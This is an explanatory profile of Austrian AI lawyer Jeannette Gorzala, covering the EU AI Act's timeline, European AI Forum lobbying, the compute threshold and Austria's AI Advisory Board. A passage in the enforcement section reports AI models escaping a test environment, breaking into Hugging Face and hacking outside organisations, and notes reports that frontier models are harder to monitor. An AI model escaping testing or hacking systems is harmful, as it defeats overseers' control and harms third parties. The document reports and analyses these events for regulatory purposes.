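# Jeannette Gorzala: Austrian lawyer working on EU AI regulation

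## From investment banking to a law practice in AI

Jeannette Gorzala is an Austrian business lawyer in Vienna who advises companies on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. She previously worked in investment banking, then as a lawyer on company takeovers. She has also been vice president of the European AI Forum, an association of AI entrepreneurs, and deputy chair of the AI Advisory Board, an expert body that began advising the Austrian government in 2024.

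### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and treating them worse for it in unrelated settings. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. They include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and tools for sensitive decisions, such as hiring or credit. Chatbots and deepfakes face lighter rules that require disclosure.

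The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A company that builds its own general-purpose model into a high-risk system has to meet both the rules for general-purpose models and those for high-risk systems, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in Austria*.

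The European Union changed the timetable in July 2026 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

| Applies from | What |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; AI literacy duty |
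| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for sexual images of real people without their consent, and for child abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generators that were on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for uses such as hiring and credit |
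| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |

### Vienna, Frankfurt and Stadler Völkel

Gorzala earned a law degree at the University of Vienna and studied international business administration at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, specialising in finance and accounting. She made study and research visits to Russia, Sweden and the United States. Her doctorate in capital market law, also from the University of Vienna, covers procedural law in public takeovers, which is roughly how authorities and courts handle a bid for a listed company.

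These details come from the Viennese law firm Stadler Völkel, which published them when it hired her. The announcement is advertising, but a law firm can be expected to check degrees. Before the law, Gorzala was an investment banking analyst in Vienna and Frankfurt for "international investment banks", and immediately before joining Stadler Völkel she worked at "an international commercial law firm". The announcement names none of these employers and gives no years. Gorzala is the only source for a period in management consulting between banking and law, which she mentioned in WomenTech Network's interview *Jeannette Gorzala, Vice President at European AI Forum*, given ahead of a 2024 conference.

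Investment bankers and takeover lawyers work on the same transactions, so the move from banking to takeover law is a smaller change than it may seem. The bankers value the company and help arrange the financing, while the lawyers draft the contracts and handle the regulatory approvals.

The announcement is undated, but a later notice from Stadler Völkel, about the firm's entry in the 2020/21 edition of JUVE's handbook of Austrian commercial law firms, put her arrival in August 2020. In the announcement, Gorzala sets up and leads two new practice groups, for artificial intelligence and digital health. The later notice calls her the "M&A lead" (mergers and acquisitions), who strengthens the corporate team with knowledge of banking, healthcare and technology, and does not mention an AI group. These descriptions can both be true. Deals were probably most of the work in 2020, and the AI group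 was probably set up in anticipation of later work, since the European Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021.

Arthur Stadler and Oliver Völkel founded the firm in 2016 and made their name with cryptocurrencies and blockchain before broadening into general business law, according to the Austrian magazine Die Macher. When Gorzala joined, Stadler said that more than three quarters of the clients were in the digital sector or sold through digital channels. Völkel singled out her experience with digital assets, on which she had published regularly. That experience may have led her from capital markets law to AI. Crypto tokens raise many of the same legal questions as shares and bonds, such as who may issue them and what buyers must be told, and the companies that issue tokens often need advice on other software too.

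In the 2024 interview, Gorzala told WomenTech Network that she had worked on digital and technology regulation for "the past four years", with much of that effort going into the drafting of the AI Act. That puts the start of her specialisation in 2020, the year of the move, which matches the employer's record. No other date in her early career is supported by both an employer's record and her own recollection.

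### go_legal and Act.AI.Now

According to *Jeannette Gorzala*, a speaker profile for the 2024 European Forum Alpbach, Gorzala founded the law firm go_legal, which specialises in business law and new technologies, and Act.AI.Now, a platform that helps organisations build AI know-how and governance. The profile lists her as chief executive of Act.AI.Now.

There is no firm date for the founding of either venture or for her departure from Stadler Völkel. She probably founded go_legal after Stadler Völkel, which would date it between August 2020 and the 2024 forum. The evidence that she founded both ventures comes from speaker profiles, which are weaker evidence than the employer's notice of her 2020 move. Organisers commonly print what a speaker sends them, so several profiles that agree may well repeat a single statement. The same caution applies to the claim that she has advised "Fortune 500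 companies and public institutions", which names no client.

UNLEASH's *Jeannette Gorzala*, a 2024 conference profile, says she prepares clients for the AI Act, advises on how to introduce AI systems, and works as an "AI Literacy Coach" who helps companies train people and set up AI governance. Governance here means routine matters, such as who may approve a new tool and who must be told when it goes wrong. Gorzala told WomenTech Network that she also helps founders of startups and small firms design AI business models that are lawful from the start.

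Other Viennese firms offer similar services. DORDA's *The way we can support you in connection with artificial intelligence* lists checks for prohibited practices, risk classification, legal analysis of particular uses, training, governance structures, and contracts for buying, developing or licensing AI. Austria has no AI statute of its own, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Austria* found no sign of one in preparation, so lawyers in Vienna work mostly from the EU's AI Act and its rules on data protection, copyright and product safety.

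### A company buys a recruitment tool

Suppose an Austrian manufacturer buys software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. What would a lawyer in this field do for it?

The first step is to classify the tool, starting with the Act's bans. Software that infers people's emotions in the workplace is illegal except for medical or safety purposes, so if the tool also scores interviewees' mood on video, that function is a serious problem whatever the rest of the product does. Simply ranking applicants is legal but high-risk, because hiring is on the Act's list of sensitive areas. Listed systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights are exempt, but the provider has to document why the exemption applies and register the system in an EU database. A careful buyer would ask to see that assessment before relying on it.

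The next step is to determine the company's own role. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Here the manufacturer is a deployer and the vendor is the provider. The Act applies even if the vendor is based in California, because the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who places AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established.

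The roles can shift if the manufacturer sets an ordinary office chatbot to rank the applicants instead of using the specialist product. It has then changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one and can become the provider itself, with duties that include risk management, technical documentation and a quality management system. Under the amended Article 25, the original vendor must help with documents and technical access unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A company that never read the vendor's terms could therefore take on all of a provider's obligations without the documents it needs to meet them.

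A company that stays a deployer has lighter duties. According to DLA Piper, it must follow the provider's instructions for use and make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose. It must also assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A junior recruiter who may not depart from the tool's ranking, for example, lacks that authority. A sensible company also keeps a file recording the tool's classification and the reasons for it, the tool's purpose, who oversees it and who received what training. Without that file, it would struggle to show later that it had done any of this.

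The high-risk requirements for hiring tools start on 2 December 2027, but they may never apply to this tool. The amended Article 111 exempts a system already on the market before that date until its design changes significantly. The recitals (the law's statement of reasons) extend the exemption to later copies of the same type and model, so even a company that buys the tool in 2028 could benefit. How useful the exemption is depends on the product. Vendors update software constantly, and sooner or later an update will count as a significant change, so it would be unwise to rely on the exemption for long.

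Enforcement in Austria is also unfinished. Breaches of the high-risk requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower ceilings for small firms. But DLA Piper, writing after the July 2026 amendments, found that Austria had not adopted its own rules on penalties or officially communicated which authorities would supervise the Act. For now, the fine is a weak reason to spend money on compliance. A better reason is that a company choosing software this winter will probably still be using it in 2028.

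### The duty to train staff

One obligation in the example applies before 2027. Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied to every provider and deployer since February 2025, whatever the risk class of the system. AI literacy is the knowledge people need to use AI systems competently and recognise their risks. Act.AI.Now's business is AI literacy, so the wording of the article directly affects Gorzala's work.

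That wording is now softer. The original article required companies to ensure their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Since 27 July 2026 they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and a new sentence adds that nobody has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. The European Union explained in the recitals that stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company, and that data indicated an extra burden, particularly on smaller ones. The same recital still calls literacy a strategic priority for companies, whatever the law requires of them.

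Much of the obligation survives. Companies must still take measures, and these must suit what their people already know, the setting in which they use the system and the people they use it on. A generic online course for the manufacturer's whole workforce is therefore a poor answer, because the recruiters and the colleague who maintains the software need to know different things. The recruiters need to know that a ranking can reproduce the bias of past hiring decisions, and when to set the ranking aside.

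The change probably has mixed effects for sellers of training. Companies still have a legal reason to buy training, since it is the most obvious measure they can take, but it is now harder to argue that the law requires a certificate or test score for each employee. Public bodies may also compete with these sellers to some extent. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and it and the member states must support companies' efforts. The recitals suggest training opportunities and information material as ways to do this.

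### Job titles and the fifteen years

Profiles of Gorzala describe the same work differently. The Alpbach forum describes her as the founder of go_legal. SwissCognitive's *Jeannette Gorzala*, an undated expert profile, calls her "Founder & CEO of go_legal", while UNLEASH uses "attorney at law" and does not name the firm. The titles are compatible, but "CEO" suggests a company with a staff, while "attorney at law" would suit someone practising alone. Neither title shows whether go_legal has other partners.

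The claims about experience are harder to reconcile. Three profiles give a figure of fifteen years or more, each time in a different field:

- WAICF's *Jeannette GORZALA*, a speaker profile for an AI event in February 2024, has more than 15 years in "the M&A industry".
- UNLEASH, also in 2024, has more than 15 years in "Corporate, M&A and digital law".
- SwissCognitive has over 15 years in corporate law, and lists the investment banking separately.

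The February version is the easiest to accept, because the M&A industry includes both bankers and lawyers, so her years as an analyst can count. The other two are true only if she had finished banking and consulting and begun her legal career by about 2009, fifteen years before 2024, or slightly later for the undated profile. That is possible, but it remains unconfirmed without dates for her bank jobs or her admission as a lawyer.

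None of the three versions describes the fifteen years as work in AI, though readers could easily assume so because all three present her as an AI expert. The UNLEASH version comes closest with "digital law", but that fits poorly with the four years of digital and technology regulation that Gorzala counted in 2024. By her count, she had about six years in that field by the end of 2026. That is still a long time in this area of law, since it covers the AI Act's whole history from the Commission's first proposal.

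## The European AI Forum and the rules for general-purpose models

Gorzala's best-documented role in the making of the AI Act was through the European AI Forum, a Brussels lobby group of national AI associations. It began in June 2020 as a conference at the end of Croatia's presidency of the EU Council. The organisers planned to hold one near the end of every presidency, but the forum grew into a permanent network, according to a page on openresearch.amsterdam. Its founders were Croatia's CroAI, Hub France IA and Germany's KI Bundesverband.

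b2match's *European AI Forum*, an entry on a networking site for events, gives 2023 as the founding year. Both dates can be right if the network acquired its legal form as a non-profit association three years after it started. On 22 May 2023, Sifted's *European AI startups have a new lobbying group in Brussels* (2023) reported a launch that fits.

The Forum counts more than 2,000 "AI entrepreneurs", but its Dutch member, the Netherlands AI Coalition, uses the same number for a mixture of small firms, large companies, organisations and individual experts. These people and firms belong to the national associations, so the number shows the Forum's reach but is weak evidence of how many of them agree with a given position. The European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (June 2026) gives a figure of more than 3,000, which includes research institutions.

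### The vice presidency, 2023 to 2025

The Forum's Austrian member is the think tank AI Austria. UNLEASH lists Gorzala as AI Austria's chief policy officer, and she probably came to the Forum through that role.

Gorzala was vice president of the Forum by 10 December 2023, when it quoted her under that title in a press statement. She may have started earlier that year, since the Dutch association dates the appointment of the other vice president, Marloes Pomp, to 2023. WAICF described Gorzala as vice president in February 2024, as did UNLEASH for its conference later that year.

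Gorzala is no longer vice president of the European AI Forum, though some profiles still call her that. The forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2025), which is dated July but includes news from late August, announced a newly elected board. Daniel Abbou stayed on as president, Chloé Plédel and Piotr Mieczkowski became vice presidents, and Kaloyan Ratchev became treasurer. AI Austria was still on the member list that the European AI Forum (2025) published that August, so a departure by AI Austria does not explain the change.

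### What the Forum asked for

The Forum started lobbying a week after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with a round table attended by Commission official Kilian Gross. In 2022 it supported a survey of startups that, according to ActuIA, AI Austria co-initiated. *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) covered 113 AI startups in six countries, including Austria, and 15 venture capital firms.

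Between 33% and 50% of the startups' systems would have counted as high-risk under the draft, compared with the 5% to 15% the Commission had assumed. About 45% of the startups considered their system general-purpose, a category the Commission's impact assessment had not covered. Liebl and Klein asked lawmakers to narrow the high-risk criteria and to remember that startups also build general-purpose AI.

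The two high-risk estimates differ widely, but the startups classified themselves, and about a third of them had not looked into the AI Act before the survey. Liebl and Klein acknowledge that they could not control for how well respondents understood the Act. A sample recruited through AI associations and startup centres is also weak evidence of the share of high-risk systems in the whole economy, which the Commission was trying to estimate.

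By October 2023 the dispute had moved to large models. Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed three tiers: transparency duties for all foundation models (large models on which others build products), extra duties for "very capable" ones, as determined by computing power, and a third set for systems with very many users. The Forum responded on 24 October with *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, which the AI companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic co-signed.

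The signatories accepted the idea of tiers but rejected the compute criterion. They argued that the amount of computation has no bearing on a model's risk, that any fixed number would need constant updating, and that developers could easily get around it. They wanted the law to separate open from closed models instead:

- All developers would document their models, including the training data, known risks and test results. They would also do internal red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.
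- Developers who published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties, and could still protect their trade secrets.
- Developers of closed models would also need external red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards.

The statement is weakest on technical points. It defines FLOPS as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, but the proposal needed the total number of operations in a training run. It also ties the measure to ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than graphics chips (GPUs), although developers train large models mostly on GPUs and the count is the same on any chip. The claim that computation and capability are uncorrelated was wrong in 2023. Companies were paying for more training computation because it had improved language models fairly predictably for years.

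The Forum's plan also has a gap, because a developer could avoid the stricter duties by publishing a very capable model, which anyone could then download and nobody could recall. Unlike the Forum's plan, RCG's *AI Act Trilogue*, a position paper from the same negotiations, proposed both to define frontier models by compute at first and to apply the rules to them whether or not they were open source.

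Lawmakers kept the compute threshold. In the European AI Forum's December 2023 press statement, *EAIF welcomes Landmark Agreement on AI Act*, Abbou still criticized the separate class of models with systemic risk. Gorzala was more positive and called the adoption of several of the Forum's recommendations "a gratifying achievement", but the statement does not list them. The final Act contains documentation duties for general-purpose models and lighter rules for open ones. Spain's proposal already had the documentation duties, so their inclusion in the Act is poor evidence of the Forum's influence.

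### A "significant role" in the AI Act?

Schrack Seconet, a Viennese maker of fire alarms and security technology, interviewed Gorzala soon after the December 2023 deal. The interview, *According to all the rules of Artificial Intelligence*, introduces her as having "played a significant role in the development process of the AI Act" but gives no example.

The Forum answered the Commission's consultation and, by its own account, was a regular "sparring partner" for the Commission, the Council and Parliament. There is much less evidence of Gorzala's personal role. She told WomenTech Network about "contributing to the formulation" of the Act but mentioned no clause or amendment. The survey's list of contributors includes Clemens Wasner for AI Austria but not her. The October statement has no named author, though her later criticism of the threshold is so close to its wording that she may well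 have worked on it.

*AI Act*, an episode of the podcast Trending Topics Tech Talk from the week of the deal, describes Gorzala more modestly, as a lawyer who followed the making of the Act in detail. The evidence supports something between the two descriptions. She was a senior representative of one of many groups that lobbied on the law, and no public document ties any of its provisions to her. The claim that she influenced the law through a "significant role" so far rests on an introduction to an interview.

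### Gorzala's verdict on the deal

In the interview, Gorzala approved of most of what the negotiators had agreed. She argued that outsiders knew far too little about general-purpose models to judge the risks, partly because the science was young and partly because the companies were secretive. She thought the Act dealt with this "very well" by requiring providers to document their models and pass information on.

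That is a good argument about secrecy. A company that builds a medical product on someone else's language model needs to know the model's limits, and before the Act it had to rely on whatever the provider chose to publish. Documentation helps less with the problem that the science is young, because a provider can fully describe its training data, design and test results and still be unable to explain why the model gives a particular answer. Independent researchers also gain less from the documentation, since most of it goes to the authorities and to companies that build on the model.

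Gorzala called biometric surveillance one of the hardest points in the talks. She considered the result balanced because it protected fundamental rights without banning the technology for the security sector. The final Act falls between the positions of Parliament, which had voted in June 2023 to ban live facial recognition in public places, and governments, which wanted room for the police. The police may use it only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They also need a national law that permits it and, except in emergencies, prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

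The Act generally treats searching recorded footage for a face as high-risk and does not ban it, so the requirements for it start only in December 2027. Someone worried that the police can reconstruct a protester's movements a week later therefore has less reason to accept Gorzala's verdict than someone worried mainly about live surveillance.

Gorzala's weakest claim in the interview was that the world was embracing Europe's approach. She cited the United States' *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* as evidence. The White House had published it in October 2022, fourteen months before the deal. It is a set of non-binding principles, such as protection from discriminatory algorithms and the option of a human alternative. The Commission's 2021 proposal could have influenced it, but similar concerns in the US and Europe would explain the overlap just as well.

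South Korea's AI Basic Act, a binding law that its parliament passed in December 2024, would have been better evidence, but it did not exist at the time. The United States has not followed. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Brussels has so far failed to persuade Donald Trump to support a global agreement on AI and hopes to have more success after the November midterms.

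### The compute threshold in numbers

Gorzala's only substantial objection was to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes systemic risk. She said such a number was "easy to circumvent".

A rule of thumb gives the computation needed to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The first two rows below roughly match Llama models that Meta released in 2024. The third is a hypothetical small model.

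| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP | No |

The simplest way for a developer to keep a model out of the stricter class is to stop training early. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model could train it on up to about 23.8 trillion tokens before crossing the threshold. Training slightly past that point would trigger the presumption while leaving the model's capabilities practically unchanged.

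Distillation is a more powerful route. A developer has a strong model write answers and trains a smaller one to imitate them, so the small model picks up abilities that would have taken far more compute to learn from raw text. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model writes all one trillion training tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model in the table. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Under the Act's recitals, generating synthetic training data counts towards the threshold, but the small model's total is still less than a tenth of the limit.

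A developer can also use more computation when the model is answering, by letting it reason at length first or by producing many answers and selecting the best. If the 70-billion-parameter model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500, each answer takes a hundred times the computation and may be much better on a hard problem. None of this computation counts as training. The extra training that teaches a model to reason this way does count, but it may not push the total over the threshold.

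So the number is a poor measure of what a model can do, and the Forum was right that it would become outdated, but the Act does not rely on it alone. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results, its types of input and output, and how many businesses and people use it. The Commission can also amend the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Gorzala mentioned in the same answer that further implementing rules would follow, so she recognized at least part of this point.

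The ways of avoiding the 10^25 FLOP threshold also help some developers more than others. Distillation requires a strong teacher model, whose developer has probably already crossed the threshold. A company that wants to sell the most capable model on the market would struggle to stay below it. The description "easy to circumvent" is therefore fair for models somewhat behind the frontier, but much less so for frontier models, where the largest risks are likely to appear first.

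A bigger weakness may be that regulators depend on what providers tell them. Uuk reports that three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter pointing out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Without it, a provider could report a lower compute figure, which is easier than distilling a model.

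### The Code of Practice and the working groups

The AI Act only outlines the duties for general-purpose models. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Signing is voluntary. According to DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code sets out measures that help providers demonstrate compliance with the Act, and a provider that does not sign has to show compliance some other way.

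The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Under the transparency chapter, providers keep up-to-date documentation of each model and give relevant information to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. The copyright chapter covers how they collect training data and handle complaints from rights holders. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, who must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

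SwissCognitive describes Gorzala as "a member of the EU AI Office Working Groups", so she presumably helped draft this Code. The European Commission divided the drafting among four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants, who had joined by answering a public call, attended the opening session in September 2024.

But the European Commission also used AI Office working groups for a later code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, and Gorzala has spoken publicly about deepfakes. SwissCognitive's profile is undated and names neither a group nor a code. Her membership remains unconfirmed, though it is plausible, since the Forum had offered in December 2023 to help put the rules for general-purpose models into practice. If the profile does refer to the 2025 Code, she was one of a very large number of participants. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the drafts, and the other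 participants sent comments.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

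The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready and to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk. He recalls the supervision before August as very cooperative.

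In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

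Uuk reports that in late November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

These incidents challenge Gorzala's faith in documentation. The Commission would not have learned from a file on a model's training and test results that the model had broken into another company's systems. To find that out, it depends on prompt incident reports and on staff who can examine a model themselves. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

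## Austria's AI Advisory Board

In early 2024 Austria set up two bodies to prepare for the AI Act. The AI Service Desk (KI-Servicestelle) answers questions from companies and citizens. The AI Advisory Board (KI-Beirat), made up of eleven experts, advises the desk and the federal government. Both are based at RTR, the Austrian regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications.

The conservative ÖVP and the Greens, who then governed together, introduced the bill in December 2023, a week after the political deal on the AI Act. Parlament Österreich's *Bericht des Verfassungsausschusses*, the constitutional committee's report on the bill, gives their reasons. They argued that AI would soon change many areas of life, that companies and public bodies needed advice on it before the new rules arrived, and that the board would add expertise RTR lacked.

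Florian Tursky, then state secretary for digitalisation, also made a commercial argument in a speech to the National Council on 31 January (Parlament Österreich, 2024). He pointed out that the large American technology companies, unlike small Austrian firms, could afford hundreds of lawyers. He wanted Austria to be able to certify AI products for the whole European market as early as possible, which he thought would give Austrian companies a competitive advantage.

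Tursky told the upper house in February that the desk would become Austria's AI authority, and he was pleased that the country was early for once (Parlament Österreich, 2024). The bill's sponsors disagreed with him about the desk's future. They called it a good starting point but left the structure of the future authority to a later law. In late November 2026 the government was still negotiating that structure.

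### Tasks, members and money

The legal basis is section 20c of the KommAustria Act, which JUSLINE's *§ 20c KOG Künstliche Intelligenz* reproduces. The board has four tasks:

- to inform and advise RTR and the ministers who deal with AI about technical, ethical and social developments;
- to follow the technology inside and outside the EU and assess what it means for Austria;
- to help the ministers and RTR set priorities;
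- to advise the government on its AI strategy, including goals and measures.

The chancellor appoints three members and the finance minister eight, each for four years. Members must have excellent knowledge of ethics, research, economics, law or technology. The board elects its chair and deputy chair from among its members by simple majority with at least two thirds present, so five votes can be enough if eight members attend. Members can claim travel costs and expenses, but section 20c provides no fee. The desk and the board together started with €700,000 a year, adjusted in line with consumer prices from 2026.

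A manufacturer that wants to know whether its recruitment software is high-risk would ask the desk. The board deals with broader matters, such as whether small firms need more help with classification. Neither can fine the manufacturer or give it a binding decision.

The board's power over the government is just as limited. It may adopt recommendations, but section 20c does not oblige any minister to follow them or even to reply, so its influence depends on its reputation and on publicity. The finance minister, with the chancellor's agreement, also sets the board's rules of procedure.

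### Gorzala and the other members

Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence. From a Human Perspective*, on the government's website, lists Gorzala under AI Austria as one of the board's eleven members. RTR's slides on the service desk's work in 2024 name Horst Bischof, the rector of Graz University of Technology, as chair and Gorzala as deputy chair. The slides are better evidence of her role than a speaker profile because RTR houses the board.

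The exact date of Gorzala's appointment is uncertain. The upper house debated the law on 15 February 2024, and two profiles from that September, Stadt Wien's *AI Expert Pool* (2024) and FH Joanneum's *TIS SpeakerInnen* (2024), list her as deputy chair. She probably took the post early in that period, because RTR's slides set out a programme for all of 2024.

The board continued after the government that created it left office. A coalition of the ÖVP, the Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the liberal NEOS took office in March 2025, and section 20c was still in force that July. In September 2025 FORWIT, the research council that advises the government on science and innovation, started a working group that cooperates closely with the board, according to FORWIT's *AI Agenda Austria*. In November 2025 *Autor:innenliste*, a list of contributors to an academic book, still described Markus Fallenböck of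 the University of Graz as a board member.

Gorzala is probably still a member of the board after the change of government, since a four-year term that began in 2024 would last until 2028. It is less certain that she is still deputy chair. The latest evidence that she held that position dates from September 2024. Some profiles still list her outdated vice presidency of the European AI Forum, so those that call her deputy chair may also be out of date.

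Tursky said that the board would consist of scientists and researchers, but the government lists only five of the eleven members under a university or the Academy of Sciences. The others come from professional associations, a technical standards organisation, the news agency APA, AI Austria and the Federal Chancellery, which the board advises. They bring practical experience, but some work for organisations with a direct interest in AI policy. Section 20c has no rule on conflicts of interest, although the rules of procedure could contain one.

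The published criticism concerned who was left off the board. During the parliamentary debate there were calls to include the social partners, the employers' and workers' organisations that traditionally help shape Austrian economic policy. Tursky called this a misunderstanding, arguing that the desk needed scientific advice, while the social partners belonged in the work on the AI strategy. A separate stakeholder forum would also include them, along with NGOs and data protection advocates.

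That reply is only partly convincing. Advising on the AI strategy is one of the board's four legal tasks, so the social partners were asking for a seat where Tursky himself said their views mattered. The stakeholder forum gives them another way to take part, but section 20c does not mention it or guarantee them any role.

### The recommendation of October 2024

On 7 October 2024, eight days after the parliamentary election, the board and FORWIT published a joint recommendation to the next government. Bischof signed for the board and the computer scientist Thomas Henzinger for FORWIT. There is no public record of what Gorzala contributed.

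FORWIT's *Empfehlung für die Schaffung von Rahmenbedingungen zur optimalen Entwicklung und Nutzung* (2024) starts from the diagnosis that Europe and Austria play little part in developing AI and that none of the leading companies is European. The two bodies wanted the AI Act to work in the same way across the EU and small firms to make much more use of AI. They had seven demands:

1. A complete revision of the 2021 AI strategy to cover large language models, followed by a concrete plan agreed with all ministries.
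2. A state secretariat for digitalisation with enough staff to coordinate AI policy across the government.
3. An independent national centre to teach the public about AI, help organisations train their staff and provide computing power.
4. Modern privacy technology in the national data strategy.
5. Participation in all European AI projects, including a possible "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre near Geneva.
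6. Better conditions for research, to persuade global AI companies to open laboratories in Austria as they have in Zurich and Munich.
7. Measures to protect trust in public institutions, media diversity and media literacy.

The fourth demand refers to differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data went into them. For example, a hospital could publish roughly how many patients had a rare disease without revealing whether someone's neighbour was among them. More noise protects people better but makes the figures less accurate, so a data strategy would also have to specify how much accuracy to give up.

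The recommendation's main weakness is that it gives no cost figures for any of its seven demands, although a national centre with its own specialists and hardware would be expensive.

The recommendation is also somewhat unclear about how to weigh risks. It emphasizes opportunities, with risks to be addressed "accordingly". In FORWIT's announcement of the recommendation, Bischof wanted opportunities and risks treated equally, while Henzinger warned against "excessive restrictions" in Austria's application of the AI Act.

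### What the government has done since

The second demand came closest to being met. Alexander Pröll became state secretary for digitalisation in the new government, but Tursky had already held a similar post. Pröll's long negotiations over an AI authority also suggest that he has limited power to coordinate the coalition.

The first demand has not yet been met. The previous government had promised a revised strategy for 2024. On 14 September 2026 Chancellor Christian Stocker asked Pröll to write a new one to replace the 2021 version, without a timetable or budget, according to the Greens' press release, APA-OTS's *Grüne/Zorba* (2026). On 19 November Pröll presented an AI agenda with 15 fields of action, which Bundeskanzleramt's *KI-Agenda* (2026) calls a "political discussion draft". His announcement, APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026), sets a target of the first half of 2027 for the strategy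 itself, more than two years after the recommendation.

Austria has made more progress on computing power. It had considered buying an AI supercomputer as the core of an AI Factory, an EU-backed centre that gives companies and researchers computing power and advice. That plan depended on extra money, according to *Beirat fur kunstliche Intelligenz*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. In March 2025 the EU's supercomputing body selected Austria to host an AI Factory. The factory does part of what the board and FORWIT wanted from a national centre, but they had also asked for an independent institution that would train teachers and civil servants.

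Pröll's agenda includes two ideas, both still only proposals, that match the fifth and sixth demands. He wants European countries to pool some of their computing capacity, on the model of the Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, and is looking for partner states. For Austrian industry he proposes a programme on "physical AI", meaning AI in machines, factories and vehicles. This differs from trying to attract the laboratories of global AI companies, and may be more realistic for a country with a strong engineering sector.

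The Chancellery has introduced a standard label for AI in the federal administration and used it first on a chatbot called "ida", according to APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026). The AI Act's disclosure duties began the next day, so they are a more likely reason for the label than the recommendation on trust.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the board's advice. In October 2026, FORWIT published further proposals, *AI Agenda Austria* (APA-OTS, 2026), which warn that people underestimate how much AI will change society and the economy. Bischof is an outside expert in FORWIT's AI working group. Pröll presented his agenda less than six weeks later and said experts had been consulted on it. They may have included members of the board. But a new government would probably have replaced a strategy from before ChatGPT anyway.

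### Gorzala on national authorities

At an event in the Austrian Parliament in April 2024, an audience member asked how other countries helped small firms with legal questions about AI. Gorzala praised the service desk as "unique" and a good starting point until an AI authority took over, according to the transcript (Parlament Österreich, 2024). "Unique" was an exaggeration, since the European Audiovisual Observatory counted Austria as the third country in Europe with such a service, after Spain and the Netherlands.

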